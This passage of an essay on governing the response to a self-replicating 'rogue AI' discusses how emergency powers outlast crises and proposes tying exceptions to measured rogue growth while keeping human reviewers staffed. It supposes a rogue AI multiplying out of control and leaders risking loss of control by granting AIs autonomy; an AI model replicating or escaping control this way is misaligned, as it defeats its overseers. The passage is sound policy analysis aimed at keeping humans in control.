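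These limits help only if agencies keep to them in a crisis. Hendrycks describes wartime leaders who are certain they will lose unless they give their AIs more autonomy, which they think carries a 10 percent chance of losing control. They may reasonably take that risk once. But an agency that takes it in ten separate crises has only about a 35 percent chance of still being in control.

Emergency powers sometimes last much longer than planned. In 2001, the US Congress put expiry dates on 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The other two lapsed in 2020, after several renewals. The PlugX warrants ended much sooner, but in that case the FBI had a task it could finish.

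The fight against a rogue AI may have no such end. General Raymond Odierno spoke of an "irreducible minimum", meaning that al-Qaeda in Iraq was very weak but could still attack occasionally. McChrystal believed the US and its allies had to keep up the pressure until Iraqis dealt with the political causes of the war. The pressure ended too early. US troops left at the end of 2011, and the group grew into the Islamic State, which captured Mosul. The elite Iraqi unit that had worked with the task force also outlasted the emergency it was built for. Shultz describes how Iraq's prime minister, Nuri al-Maliki, increasingly used it against his political enemies.

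If defenders contain a rogue AI without eliminating it, officials can always say that the emergency isn't over. A law could instead tie each exception to something measurable. For example, it might let defenders disconnect machines without approval only while the rogue population was doubling more than once a week. Someone outside the agency would have to measure the growth, because the agency would lose powers if growth slowed.

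The agency would also have to remain able to work without the exception. If it removes 3,000 copies a day and each review takes an officer five minutes, it needs about 31 officers working eight-hour shifts. If the agency dismisses those officers once the defender is working on its own, it can restore the approval rule in a day, but hiring and training people to carry it out could take months.
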